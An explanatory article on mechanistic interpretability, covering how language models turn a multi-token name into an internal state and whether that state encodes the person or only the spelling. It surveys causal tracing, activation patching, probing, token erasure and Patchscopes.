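# Whether language models represent a person's identity apart from the spelling of the name, and how patching can test it

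## Names, hidden states and patching: the background

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and predicts how it continues. Many of the questions users ask these models are about people, who appear in the input only as words. The prompts "Samuel Clemens was born in" and "Mark Twain was born in" have the same correct continuation (Florida, Missouri) because Mark Twain was the pen name of Samuel Clemens, but the two names share no words. A model that completes both prompts correctly may form one internal state that represents the man, whichever name it is given, or it may have learned his birthplace separately for each name without connecting the two.

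We cannot tell which from the answers alone. Correct answers under both names are consistent with either explanation. So is a wrong answer under one of them, since a model could have an internal representation of Clemens and fail to reach it from the rarer name. The answers do show that the choice of name matters. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same factual questions under different names for the same subject, covering people, organisations and other things. In a preliminary test on Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, the model answered correctly under one name and incorrectly under the other in 23.7% of 14,489 question pairs. It gave David Guetta's occupation as "DJ", but gave "actor" for Jack Back, a pseudonym of his. It also got the occupation of the baseball player Stan Coveleski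 right, but answered "actor" when one letter of his surname was wrong ("Covaleski"). To find out why, researchers have to look at what happens inside the model between the name and the answer.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model receives these tokens rather than letters or whole names. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, receives "Albert Einstein" as two tokens. Tokenizers split less common names into fragments. The GPT models studied in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) receive the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea as "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The splits differ between models, and a small spelling mistake can change them, so two spellings that look nearly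 alike to a person may reach the model as rather different sequences.

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers (8,192 of them in Llama 3.3 70B), and then updates these vectors in a series of layers (80 in the same model). The vector at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. Each layer contains two components. The attention block moves information between positions: it lets the state at one token draw on the states at other tokens. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", a small feed-forward network) works on one position at a time and transforms whatever is already there. Both add their output to the existing state, so that for token *i* and layer *l*

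new state(*i*, *l*) = old state(*i*, *l* − 1) + attention output(*i*, *l*) + MLP output(*i*, *l*)

Researchers call the running total at a position its residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. To produce a second token, it appends the first to the text and runs again.

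Attention lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), who built a tool that shows non-experts these internal states, point out in *PatchLens* that the architecture therefore fixes which states could have contributed to any given one. In a text that opens with "Mark Twain", the state at "Mark" is the same as it would be if the next word were "Zuckerberg" or "Antony". The model doesn't have the whole name until "Twain". Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) give the example of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* At "Diana", the text so far fits a goddess as well as a princess. By decoding states into text, a technique covered in its own section below, they found that a 40-layer model typically identified what a mention referred to at the mention's last token, within the first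 20 layers.

### The last name token and causal tracing

Within a name, only the last token can attend to the whole name. It is therefore a natural place for the model to gather facts about the person, but experiments have to show whether models do so. Most later work builds on the causal tracing experiment that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) report in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They took 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) could complete, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and ran the model on each in three ways.

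The clean run recorded every hidden state. The corrupted run added random noise to the vectors of the name's tokens before the first layer, with a spread three times that of ordinary token vectors. This garbled the name, and the average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0% to 8.47%. The restored run garbled the name in the same way but reset one hidden state to its clean-run value and let the model compute the rest. The indirect effect of that state is the gain in probability over the corrupted run. Repeating this for every position and layer shows which states carry the fact.

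The map showed strong effects in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there. The other, a new finding, was the last name token in the middle layers. Restoring a single state there, at layer 15, recovered on average 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost to the noise. MLP blocks accounted for most of the effect at this position, with a peak of 6.6 points against 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP blocks take in a state that encodes the subject and output stored facts about it.

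Geva and colleagues traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J recall a fact about a subject. Early MLP blocks add words related to the subject to the hidden state at the last token of the name, and attention in the upper layers then carries the requested fact to the end of the prompt. Switching off several consecutive early MLP blocks cut the share of subject-related words in the state by about 88%, whereas switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

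Some names and models do not follow this pattern. For Madame de Montesson's place of death, Meng and colleagues found that the decisive token was "Madame", at the start of the name. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), Choe, Cho and colleagues repeated the tracing on a range of models. They found the early MLP pattern again in GPT and LLaMA models, but early attention at the last token of the name mattered more in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen. Researchers also dispute what tracing locates. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) showed that a stored fact can be changed by editing weights at layers other than the ones identified by tracing, so a strong tracing effect is a poor guide to where the fact is stored.

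Causal tracing has a more basic limit for the question of identity, because the restored state comes from a run on the same name. The restoration would work whether that state represented Mark Twain the person or only identified the tokens "Mark" and "Twain", since later layers could look up the facts from either kind of state. Causal tracing therefore gives a good idea of where to look, but it can't show which of the two the state represents.

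### Activation patching, step by step

Causal tracing is one form of activation patching, in which an experimenter copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another and observes how the output changes. The more common form uses two intact prompts instead of noise. The tutorial *Activation Patching the Residual Stream* gives an example about people, using Llama 3.3 70B. The prompt is a question about which of Brad Pitt, Isaac Newton and Michael Jackson shares a profession with a named person.

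1. Source run: the prompt names Albert Einstein. The experimenter saves the hidden state at every position and layer. The logit of "Isaac", the first token of the right answer, is 20.06.
2. Unpatched target run: the prompt is identical except that it names Taylor Swift. The model now answers "Michael", and the logit of "Isaac" is 16.38.
3. Patched target run: the model reads the Taylor Swift prompt again, but at one chosen position and layer the experimenter overwrites its hidden state with the one saved from the Einstein run. The model computes everything after that point from the replaced state.
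4. Measurement: the experimenter notes how far the logit of "Isaac" has climbed from 16.38 towards 20.06. No movement scores 0 and the full distance scores 1, so a patched logit of about 18.2 would score one half.

The prompt has 28 tokens and the model has 80 layers, so a full sweep takes 2,240 patched runs. Both names are two tokens long, which keeps the positions aligned. In the early layers, the strongest effects came from patches at "Einstein", the last token of the name. By layer 34, they came from patches at the last token of the prompt. The exact layers mean little because this is only one pair of prompts, but the overall pattern matches the tracing results.

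Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish between showing that a state is sufficient for an answer and showing that it is necessary. If patching a state from the Einstein run into the Swift run produces the Einstein answer, that state was sufficient for the answer in that setting. To test necessity, one patches states from the Swift run into the Einstein run and looks for those that break the correct answer about Einstein. Neither result implies the other, because a model may hold the same information in two places. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that an effect found by patching one component at a time may not carry over when another component also changes.

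Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a patch traces only what differs between the two prompts. If one prompt is about Angela Merkel as leader of a country and the other is about Joe Biden, patching finds the parts of the model that distinguish Merkel from Biden but misses the parts that treat both simply as political leaders. Einstein and Swift are different people, and their names also differ in every token. A successful patch therefore shows that the state carries something that distinguishes the two, which could be the person or the spelling.

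Separating a person's identity from the spelling of the name requires pairs in which only one of them changes. Aliases, such as Samuel Clemens and Mark Twain, are different names for the same person, and namesakes are different people with the same name. Copying the state for "Samuel Clemens" into a prompt about Mark Twain's birthplace is uninformative, because the right answer is the same before and after, so an unchanged output is not evidence either way. A decisive test needs a less direct design with controls and a scoring rule, which a later section describes.

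### What a probe shows

Many studies of hidden states use a probe instead, which is easier to run. The experimenter collects hidden states from many texts, labels each with a property, such as the person's occupation or which person the text is about, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the state. If the classifier does well on states it was not trained on, the states contain information about the property in a form the classifier can extract.

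*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the reasons for caution about probes. One is that a probe with enough capacity can memorise that the token "Twain" goes with "writer", and so score well on states that record only the token. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can only memorise, and subtract that score from its score on the real labels. They call the difference selectivity, and it tends to be higher for simple linear probes than for complex ones.

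Even a selective probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information. The experimenter trains the probe after the model has been trained, and the model's later layers may not use what the probe detects. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this by comparing models trained on tasks that required a grammatical property, such as tense, with models trained on tasks that did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both.

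*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) found the same gap in Qwen3-32B, using characters invented for the prompt. When the text described Alice and then Bob, a probe could read Alice's trait from the tokens about Bob. Yet to answer a plain question, such as who in the story is tall, the model used the tokens about Alice herself, not the copy in the tokens about Bob. It did use the copy for other purposes, such as working out who came after Alice. So a probe that identifies Mark Twain in a hidden state gives a reason to patch that state, but the patch is still needed to test whether the model uses that information.

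### Three accounts of what the state holds

Of the possible accounts of the state at the last name token, the literal-token account claims the least. It holds that the state records which tokens the model has read, and that the model looks up facts from those tokens. There is some direct evidence for such lookups. Geva and colleagues examined cases where attention delivered the answer. In 30.2% of those cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head already linked one of the name's tokens to that answer. The decisive "Madame" in Madame de Montesson looks like another such lookup.

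According to the name-unit account, the model does combine a name's tokens into something new. "Mark Twain" becomes a single item with its own facts, much as a reader takes "hot dog" as one expression. But the item is still tied to that written name. "Samuel Clemens" would be a second item, and the model would store the birthplace separately for each. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) interprets strong early attention at the name's last token in GPT-J as probably reflecting the model "recognizing and chunking" the name, which fits this account.

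On the identity account, the hidden state represents the person and is much the same however the text refers to them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss the evidence needed for such a claim, using a feature (a direction in the space of hidden states) that researchers at Anthropic found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions, in several languages and in pictures, which shows sensitivity. It reached its highest values only for that bridge, which shows specificity. When the researchers forced it far above its normal range, the model produced text identifying itself as the bridge, which shows a causal role. A person known under several names may be a harder case than a landmark. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) similarly reports single neurons that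 respond to an entity across typos, acronyms and languages, and interprets them as giving access to a "canonical identity representation".

The identity account requires a state specific enough to pick out one person. A weaker variant, in which the state holds only a bundle of attributes, is easily mistaken for it. The attributes "US president, 2000s" would be the same for every spelling of George W. Bush and would let the model answer many questions about him correctly. They would also fit Bill Clinton and Barack Obama, who each held office for part of that decade. Similarly, the words that Geva and colleagues read out of GPT-J's state for the American football player Joe Montana included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired", which also describe many other men. A list of top words may leave out whatever distinguishes Montana, so this does not establish the attribute-bundle variant,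 but it does show that a state can look richly personal without picking out one person.

The table shows what each view predicts about the hidden state at the end of a mention. There, "same" means interchangeable for questions about the person, since hidden states from different texts will never match number for number.

| Mention | Literal-token account | Name-unit account | Identity account | Attribute-bundle variant |
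|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias ("Samuel Clemens" for "Mark Twain") | Different state; facts available only if the model learned them for these tokens too | Different state; a second unit with its own facts | Same state | Same state, and the same again for similar writers |
| Misspelling ("Mark Twian") | Different state wherever the tokens differ | Same state if the model maps the error onto the familiar unit, otherwise no unit | Same state, if enough of the name survives to recognise | Same state, or a vaguer version of it |
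| Namesake (Michael Jordan the basketball player, Michael Jordan the computer scientist) | Same state for both people | Same state for both people | Different states, once earlier text settles who is meant | Different states if the attributes differ, as here; same state for two namesakes with like careers |
| Another script ("Марк Твен") | Different state | Different state; a separate unit | Same state | Same state |
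| Description without a name ("the author of *Huckleberry Finn*") | A record of the description's words | No name, so no unit | Same state as for the name | Same state as for anyone who fits the attributes |

Some rows are more informative than others. A misspelling that doesn't change the answer counts against the literal-token account but hardly separates the other views, because a model could learn to correct spelling without representing the person. Aliases and descriptions test the name-unit account more strongly. Namesakes test the reverse, whether one spelling can lead to two states. The clarifying words have to come before the name, because attention is backward-looking. In "Michael Jordan, the computer scientist" they come too late to affect the state at "Jordan", so finding identical states there for the two namesakes would not be evidence against the identity account.

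All of these predictions also assume that the model has learned that the two names belong to the same person. If it never learned that Jack Back is David Guetta, every account predicts different states for the two names. More than one account could also be correct, each at different layers of the model. A state could first represent the tokens, then the name as a unit, and finally the person.

### Which "later layers"?

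That last possibility invites the claim that identity emerges "in later layers", which could mean later layers at the last name token or at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) patched both positions in four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that they behave very differently. The prompts were about things like the capital of a country or the past tense of a verb, and none were about people.

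In early and middle layers, copying the state at the token for the country or verb changed the answer 90 to 100% of the time, while copying the state at the prompt's final token did so only about 2.4% of the time. In late layers, patches at the final token succeeded in 88 to 97% of cases and patches at the country or verb in only 2 to 4%, because the information had already moved to the final token. The switch came around layers 20 to 22 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, but not until layer 32 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B.

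A patch at a late layer of the last name token may thus fail only because the information has already moved to later tokens. A patch at the end of the prompt can succeed for reasons unrelated to identity. At late layers, the final token's state in either "Samuel Clemens was born in" or "Mark Twain was born in" may hold little more than the answer, "Florida". The two states would then be interchangeable because both prompts have the same answer, even in a model that had never connected Clemens with Twain. Evidence about identity has to come from the last name token, at layers where a patch there still changes the output.

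## How the tokens of a name become one state, and how much spelling survives

According to the name-unit account, the model has combined a name's tokens into one item by the last token of the name. Some researchers have analyzed the layers that would combine them. Others have tried to recover the tokens from the resulting state, with results that seem contradictory at first. Within the early layers, simple probes stop being able to recover the tokens, yet the model itself can often write out the whole name from that one state.

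### Why adding up the tokens fails

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), the most detailed study of the fusing layers, examines how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, gets from an athlete's name to a sport. The model was given one worked example (Tiger Woods and golf) and then a prompt such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The study used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players, and for each of them the model put more than half of its probability on the right sport.

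The Google DeepMind team then simplified the model piece by piece, checking after each change how often it still gave the right sport. Three stages remained. Attention in layers 0 and 1 moves information from the earlier name tokens to the last one. The MLP blocks of layers 2 to 6 turn that mixture into a state from which the sport is easy to read. Attention heads in later layers, chiefly one in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt. When the team replaced this last stage with a fixed linear readout built from the layer-16 head, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%, and the same readout was already about 90% accurate after layer 6. Deleting the text before the name made little difference, so the model retrieves the athlete's sport when it processes the name, even if nothing before it mentions sport.

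For two-token names, the team could reduce the first stage to adding a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. These sums still led to the right sport for 86% of athletes when passed through the five MLP blocks.

A sum is an awkward basis for looking up a person. Michael Jordan and Michael Smith share the "Michael" part, but sharing a first name doesn't make two people any likelier to play the same sport. The problem goes deeper than a misleading resemblance. Suppose a basketball detector reads the sum linearly, so that its score for a name is a number for the first name plus a number for the surname. Then, whatever the numbers are,

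score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, so both scores on the left should be above the detector's threshold. At least one score on the right must then be above it too, so the detector will respond to a Michael Duncan or a Tim Jordan who may never have played basketball.

### Single-step detokenization, and hash and lookup

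MLP blocks can get around this because they are not linear, and the team considered two ways they might perform "detokenization", the field's word for combining tokens into larger units. Under the single-step hypothesis, individual neurons act as AND gates. Let M be 1 if the first name is Michael and J be 1 if the surname is Jordan, and let each be 0 otherwise. A neuron that outputs max(0, M + J − 1) then responds to Michael Jordan but not to Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. Many such neurons, each used for many names, would write every known fact about the athlete straight into the state. This hypothesis closely resembles the literal-token account because it has no intermediate step between tokens and facts.

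The hash-and-lookup hypothesis adds a step between reading a name's tokens and retrieving facts. A hash function gives even similar inputs unrelated, random-looking outputs. On this hypothesis, the first few MLP blocks give "Michael Jordan" its own vector, nearly perpendicular to every other name's, and later blocks use that vector to look up facts. This vector would be the kind of item the name-unit account describes.

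The Google DeepMind team's tests counted against the single-step hypothesis. If every neuron worked directly from the tokens, the MLP blocks would not depend on one another's output. But cutting the connections between them hurt performance, especially the connections leading out of layer 2. Under this hypothesis, the same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person. The team collected nine facts that the model could recall about Michael Jordan, including his shirt number and his part in *Space Jam*, and replaced the output of each neuron in turn with its average over all athletes. A neuron's importance for one fact poorly predicted its importance for another. The only moderate correlation was between two facts whose answers are both years, his 1984 draft and the 1992 Olympics.

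A further test measured how much more a neuron responds to the full name than its parts would lead one to expect:

excess = (Michael Jordan) − (other Jordans) − (other Michaels) + (names with neither)

Each bracket stands for the neuron's average activation on those names. The excess is zero for a neuron that only adds up the tokens and positive for one that acts as an AND gate. Among neurons that feed the layer-16 head directly, the neuron's own activation step produced a median of about 23% of the excess. The rest was already in its input, so earlier blocks must have started combining the names.

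The hash-and-lookup hypothesis fit the results better, though not in its pure form. A probe for the sport improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with one larger jump between layers 4 and 5. A pure hash scrambles names without regard to whose they are, so it would have kept the probe at chance until the lookup began. The early blocks also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which a pure hash could not do. But the blocks did partly break down the additive structure. On a scale from 0% (fully additive) to 100% (no additive structure left), most MLP outputs reached 60 to 70%, and the hidden state rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6.

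That last figure matters for the question of spelling because roughly half of the additive structure is still there at layer 6, where the sport is already easy to read. The model has added something specific to "Michael Jordan" without removing what "Michael" and "Jordan" each contribute.

Nanda and colleagues call the product a "multi-token embedding" because the early MLP blocks work like the table that gives each token its starting vector, except that the entries are whole names. They never worked out how the weights implement this table, and Nanda later described the results as fairly negative. The results are still encouraging for the name-unit account, but the study covers only one kind of fact and did not compare different names for one athlete, so it doesn't test whether "Babe Ruth" and "George Herman Ruth" end up in similar states. The team guesses that when two people share a name,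 the model either ignores the less famous one or looks up a combined entry and later uses context to tell them apart.

### Ordinary words, where there is something to compare with

It is hard to tell when a model has fused the tokens of "Michael Jordan" into one state, because nobody knows what that state should look like. Ordinary words can provide a reference. Llama 2 7B has a single token for "poor", but an experimenter can feed the model "po" and "or" instead and compare the resulting state with the state for the single token.

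Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, measured the similarity near the end of the network for a pool of 8,933 such words. The split "po|or" works (0.91, where 1 is a perfect match), while "err|or" fails (0.48). The final piece is the same in both, so the difference must come from what attention brings from the first piece. Across 6,409 such pairs, they copied the output of the attention block in layer 1 from the successful run into the failed one. This alone moved the failed state 53% of the way towards the other word. In pairs that share the first piece, such as "fo|lder" and "fo|od", copying the attention output moved the state only 1% of the way, while copying the MLP output of the same layer moved it 53%.

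So attention brings in the earlier piece and the MLP block combines it with the later one, much as with the athletes. Busigin and Pinter found this pattern in all twelve models they tested, but the number of layers varied. In Llama 2 7B, two-piece words were mostly complete by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6, while models that use learned vectors for absolute token positions needed 5 to 10 layers even for short words.

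*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) argues that the MLP blocks retrieve whole words from an "inner lexicon" larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. The researchers tested words that normally take several tokens by placing the last token's state in a prompt to repeat the word, using Patchscopes (described in the next section). Llama 2 7B produced the full word in 64% of cases from states in layers 5 to 7. No layer's state worked for 22.6% of the words, so the lexicon seems to have gaps.

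They also swapped, deleted or inserted a letter in one-token words. In about 40% of cases, the state at the misspelled word's last piece was closest to the vector for the correctly spelled word. This suggests that a misspelling can reach the familiar unit, as the name-unit account allows. It doesn't show that the state has lost all trace of the error, because they compared it only with words in the vocabulary, which rarely included the misspelled form.

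One of their experiments tests something close to recalling facts about a named person. They split one-token country names in two and asked for the capital, which the model got right 88% of the time. When they switched off the MLP updates that carried the country's name, in only about 5% of layers, accuracy fell to 41%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen updates lowered it only to 74%. Retrieving the fact evidently depends on the rebuilt name.

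Researchers disagree about whether "retrieve" is the right verb. Busigin and Pinter scaled the MLP output up and down, saw the similarity change smoothly with no threshold, and concluded that the model doesn't retrieve discrete entries. That inference seems too quick, because scaling a vector fetched whole from a table would also have a gradual effect. Neither study settles the question for people's names. Busigin and Pinter say their method can't handle names of two or more tokens, which have no one-token form to compare with.

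### Token erasure

If the last token's state stands for the whole name, one might expect it to contain a record of the earlier tokens. The state at "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, would include some trace of "Star". Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) tested for such a record in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. They trained a separate linear probe for every layer and each of five positions: the current token, the three before it and the one after. Each probe predicts the token from the model's entire vocabulary, which is about 32,000 tokens for Llama-2-7b and 128,000 for Llama-3-8b. They trained the probes on a random sample of 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large and varied text collection, and not on names in particular.

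Feucht and colleagues first compared the last token of each subject with all the other tokens in 5,063 factual prompts that Llama-2-7b completes correctly. At the last subject token, the probes for the current and previous tokens lost accuracy sharply in the early layers, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. By around layer 10, both tokens had become much harder to recover. Other tokens showed no such drop. The drop appeared again at the last tokens of 80,606 multi-token words from Wikipedia and 36,723 multi-token named entities, and Llama-3-8b behaved similarly.

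If the probes failed at the last token of a name because they had seen too few names in training, they should also fail at the first and middle tokens, but Feucht and colleagues found a much milder decline there. Single-token subjects are even stronger evidence against this explanation. For these, the probe for the previous token was right nearly 100% of the time, so the record of the preceding token stays readable when the model has nothing to fuse.

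Feucht and colleagues then tried running the inference backwards, using erasure to discover what a model treats as a unit. For a sequence of *n* tokens that ends at position *q*, they defined an erasure score

ψ = [δ(*q*, 0) + Σ ± δ(*t*, *i*)] / (1 + 2*n*)

Here δ(*t*, *i*) is the drop, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that the probe at position *t* gives to the correct token *i* places away. The sum covers every token in the sequence and the two places before it. A term counts as positive if the token that became unreadable is in the sequence and as negative if it is outside. A high score therefore means that the state has lost information about the sequence's own tokens but kept information about the neighbouring ones.

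The score is a weak detector of units. On 500 Wikipedia articles, it picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or named entities, but they made up less than 2% of all such words and entities in the text. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences it picked out were multi-token words or named entities, with the fighter "Chuck Liddell" listed among fragments such as "by per capita income". The finding that erasure occurs at the end of known names is solid, but erasure somewhere in a text is poor evidence that the model represents the tokens there as a unit. The study covers only Llama models and entities they know.

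"Erasure" is misleading if it suggests that the information is gone. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same last-token state. The proof uses the distance between the two states as a real-analytic function of the model's weights, a kind of smooth function that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. Some choice of weights always separates the two prompts, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Random starting weights fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one, and ordinary training never moves them onto it. Billions of comparisons in six models found no two prompts with the same state.

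In principle, then, the last state always determines the whole input, but recovering the input from it is difficult. Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm needs the hidden states at every position, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to the computation. The theorem doesn't favour the literal-token account, because the states for "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" may differ too little to affect any answer.

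The state may also still contain the first name in a form that the probes can't read. The probes learned one way of reading the previous token from general text, and they would miss the first name if the model stores it in a different direction once it has recognised a full name. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) gives some support to this possibility. It applies two different matrices to the last-token state of a word. One brings out meaning and works better for relations such as a country and its capital, while the other brings out the written form and does well on pairs such as "quick" and "quickly". The same state can thus contain information about form as well as meaning, which a suitable probe could read.

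### Writing the name back out

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, decoded names with the model itself, a far more powerful reader than a linear probe. They took the hidden state at the last token of a name in a news sentence and put it into the input of a new run, where a token's vector would normally go. Beside it they placed an extra vector, trained to make the model write out the name. They trained one such vector for each layer and left the model's weights unchanged. The vector works roughly as an instruction to "write this out". Because the same vector serves every name, it can hold little information about the names themselves.

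The names came from CoNLL-2003, a standard set of news texts with people, places and organisations marked, and had a median length of three tokens. The best models (Pythia-6.9B, Phi-2 and Phi-3) reproduced up to 65% of them exactly. States from the middle layers worked best. Phi-2 rose from 64% to 93% when the run also included the original sentence, which let the model copy the name. Attention heads that copy earlier text probably do much of this copying; *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found that models began to paraphrase when the heads that copy tokens were disabled.

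To see whether this ability is specific to names, Morand and colleagues trained new vectors to recover random three-token sequences from the same texts. Phi-2 recovered only 9% of them without the sentence in view. With the sentence in view, it only had to find the token and copy it along with the two before it, yet it recovered at most 19%. The model seems to readily detect where a name begins, but not where an arbitrary string does. This fits with *ToMMeR* (2025), which found that signals marking entity mentions appear very early and stay largely stable through the intermediate layers.

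A name's frequency in the Pile mattered more than its number of tokens, so long but frequent names came out well and short but rare ones came out badly. Morand and colleagues could get the model to write almost any name of reasonable length from a single vector by optimising that vector directly, so the state has enough room for rare names. But the model doesn't normally store a rare name in the state at the name's last token, perhaps because it can attend to the earlier tokens.

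If the text had "NYC" and the model wrote "New York City", the scoring counted that as a failure. The 65% therefore measures how often the state led to the right string, and is a lower bound on how often it led to the right entity.

The same trained vectors can decode the state at any token. Morand and colleagues call this tool the Entity Lens. Applied to "The City of Lights iconic landmark" in Phi-2, it gives "Paris, the City of Light" at the word "Lights" in layer 11, plain "Paris" in layer 26, and "Eiffel Tower" at "landmark" in the last layer. In another example, about the mathematicians Gaston Julia and Mandelbrot, it gives "Mandelbrot" at the words "the latter". This is weak evidence that the state there identifies him without his name, because in this case the lens had access to the sentence and also gave "Mandelbrot" at the neighbouring comma.

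### Recovered spelling need not be stored spelling

Linear probes can't find the earlier tokens in the state, but the model can write them out from it. These findings are compatible because a model can produce tokens that the state it is given doesn't contain. A linear probe uses only the state, whereas the reconstruction experiment passes the state through the entire model again, so the output can also depend on what the model learned in training about which names exist and how people write them.

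Models do something similar with single tokens, which they receive without the letters. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, found that LLaMA3-8B could still spell 94.4% of the tokens they tried. They also trained probes to read the letters from each token's starting vector. For the three models with larger vocabularies, including LLaMA3-8B, the probes usually got the first letter but did worse and worse on later ones. When the model was spelling, the letters became readable in its middle and upper layers, so it appears to work out much of the spelling when a task calls for it.

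A baseline reported by Morand and colleagues shows that a model can sometimes guess a whole name from its last token. Before the first layer, the vector at the last token contains nothing about the tokens before it. "Mandelbrot", for example, is split into "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t", and its final vector is the same as for any other "t". Yet Phi-2 wrote 33% of the names correctly from these vectors. Only about 13% of the test names are a single token (by Pythia's tokenizer), so for roughly one name in five the model must have supplied earlier tokens that were not in the vector. Informed guessing from the last token could therefore account for about half of the 64% that Phi-2 achieved at its best layer.

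The other half needs information from the earlier tokens, but the form of that information is less clear. A random sample of Phi-2's failures supports more than one answer. "IGLS" came out as "GLIS" and "Lahd" as "Hlad", which looks like a state that holds the pieces but has lost their order. Similarly, "ITALY" came out as "YALIT" when Morand and colleagues averaged the bare vectors of all the tokens in a name, which preserves the tokens but discards their order. But "Rangoon" came out as "Yangon", the newer name of the same city, and "Major" as "John Major". Roberto Mancini became Carlo Mazzone, another figure in Italian football, and Kim Pan Keun became Lee Dong-kook, also a South Korean footballer. These last two outputs kept the nationality and the sport but named a different person, as the attribute-bundle variant would predict.

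Averaging the states over all of a name's tokens, instead of using only the last one, made it easier for the model to write the name but harder to get from a landmark to its country with a simple linear map. What helps the model respell a name evidently differs somewhat from what it needs for facts about the thing named.

The table lists findings that would show whether the state stores the name's tokens or represents the name as a single unit, with the spelling kept in the model's memory.

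| Test at the last name token | The state stores the tokens | The state holds a unit that the model respells |
|---|---|---|
| Invented name made of familiar parts ("Michael Duncan") | The model writes it out about as well as a famous name | The model fails or writes a famous name instead |
| Errors on known names | Wrong letters or wrong order | Another name for the same person, or a similar person |
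| Probe trained on the last tokens of some names and tested on others | It reads the first name | It does no better than guessing from the surname |
| Removing the directions in which probes find earlier tokens | The model can no longer write the name | The model still writes the name |
| Misspelling ("Mark Twian") | The misspelling comes back | "Mark Twain" comes back |

The existing evidence leans towards the right-hand column for well-known names and towards a partial, jumbled record of the tokens for rare ones. The effect of frequency and the 9% for random strings both resemble the result listed for a unit in the first row. But random strings differ from names in more than familiarity, so invented names would be a much better control. Additive structure survives to layer 6 in Pythia 2.8B, so a state could hold both a unit and some record of the tokens, which is a reason not to expect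 a clear-cut answer.

Even a clear result in favour of a unit would not show whether the unit represents a name or a person. Cases that exact-match scoring discards can help settle this. Suppose the model reads "Samuel Clemens" and then has to write the name out from the state at "Clemens" alone. It should write "Samuel Clemens" on the name-unit account, but more often "Mark Twain" on the identity account, because most texts call him that. The change from "Rangoon" to "Yangon" fits the identity account, but it is a single example and concerns a city.

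## Reading a description of a person out of one hidden state

A model that writes "Diana, Princess of Wales" from a hidden state may have recovered only the string. An experimenter can use a different prompt to ask for a description of the person. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a general method for doing this. From the state at the last token of Diana's name, one model wrote the years of her birth and death and whom she married. Whether the state itself represents Diana depends on how much of this information it already contained and how much the model added while writing.

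### How a Patchscope works

The method uses a source prompt that contains the name and a target prompt that has a placeholder, the letter "x", where a name would normally go. For descriptions, the target prompt starts with three worked examples, which describe Syria ("Country in the Middle East"), Leonardo DiCaprio ("American actor") and, in a longer line, Samsung. The prompt ends with "x", so a model that continues the pattern will write a colon and a description of x.

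The copying is ordinary activation patching. The experimenter saves the hidden state at the name's last token after one layer of the source run (the source layer). They then replace the state at "x" with the saved state at a chosen layer of the target run (the target layer) and let the model continue the text. If necessary, a mapping converts the saved state into a form the target run can use before the replacement.

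Formally, four things pick out the state to be read: a source prompt *S*, a position *i*, a model *M* and a layer *l*. A Patchscope is a choice of five more, (*T*, *i*′, *f*, *M*′, *l*′), namely the target prompt, the position of the placeholder, the mapping, the target model and the target layer. The patch itself is

*h*′(*i*′, *l*′) ← *f*(*h*(*i*, *l*))

where *h* is a state in the source run and *h*′ a state in the target run. When a model reads its own states, *f* usually leaves the vector unchanged. When a different model does the reading, *f* is a linear or affine map that the experimenter has fitted beforehand.

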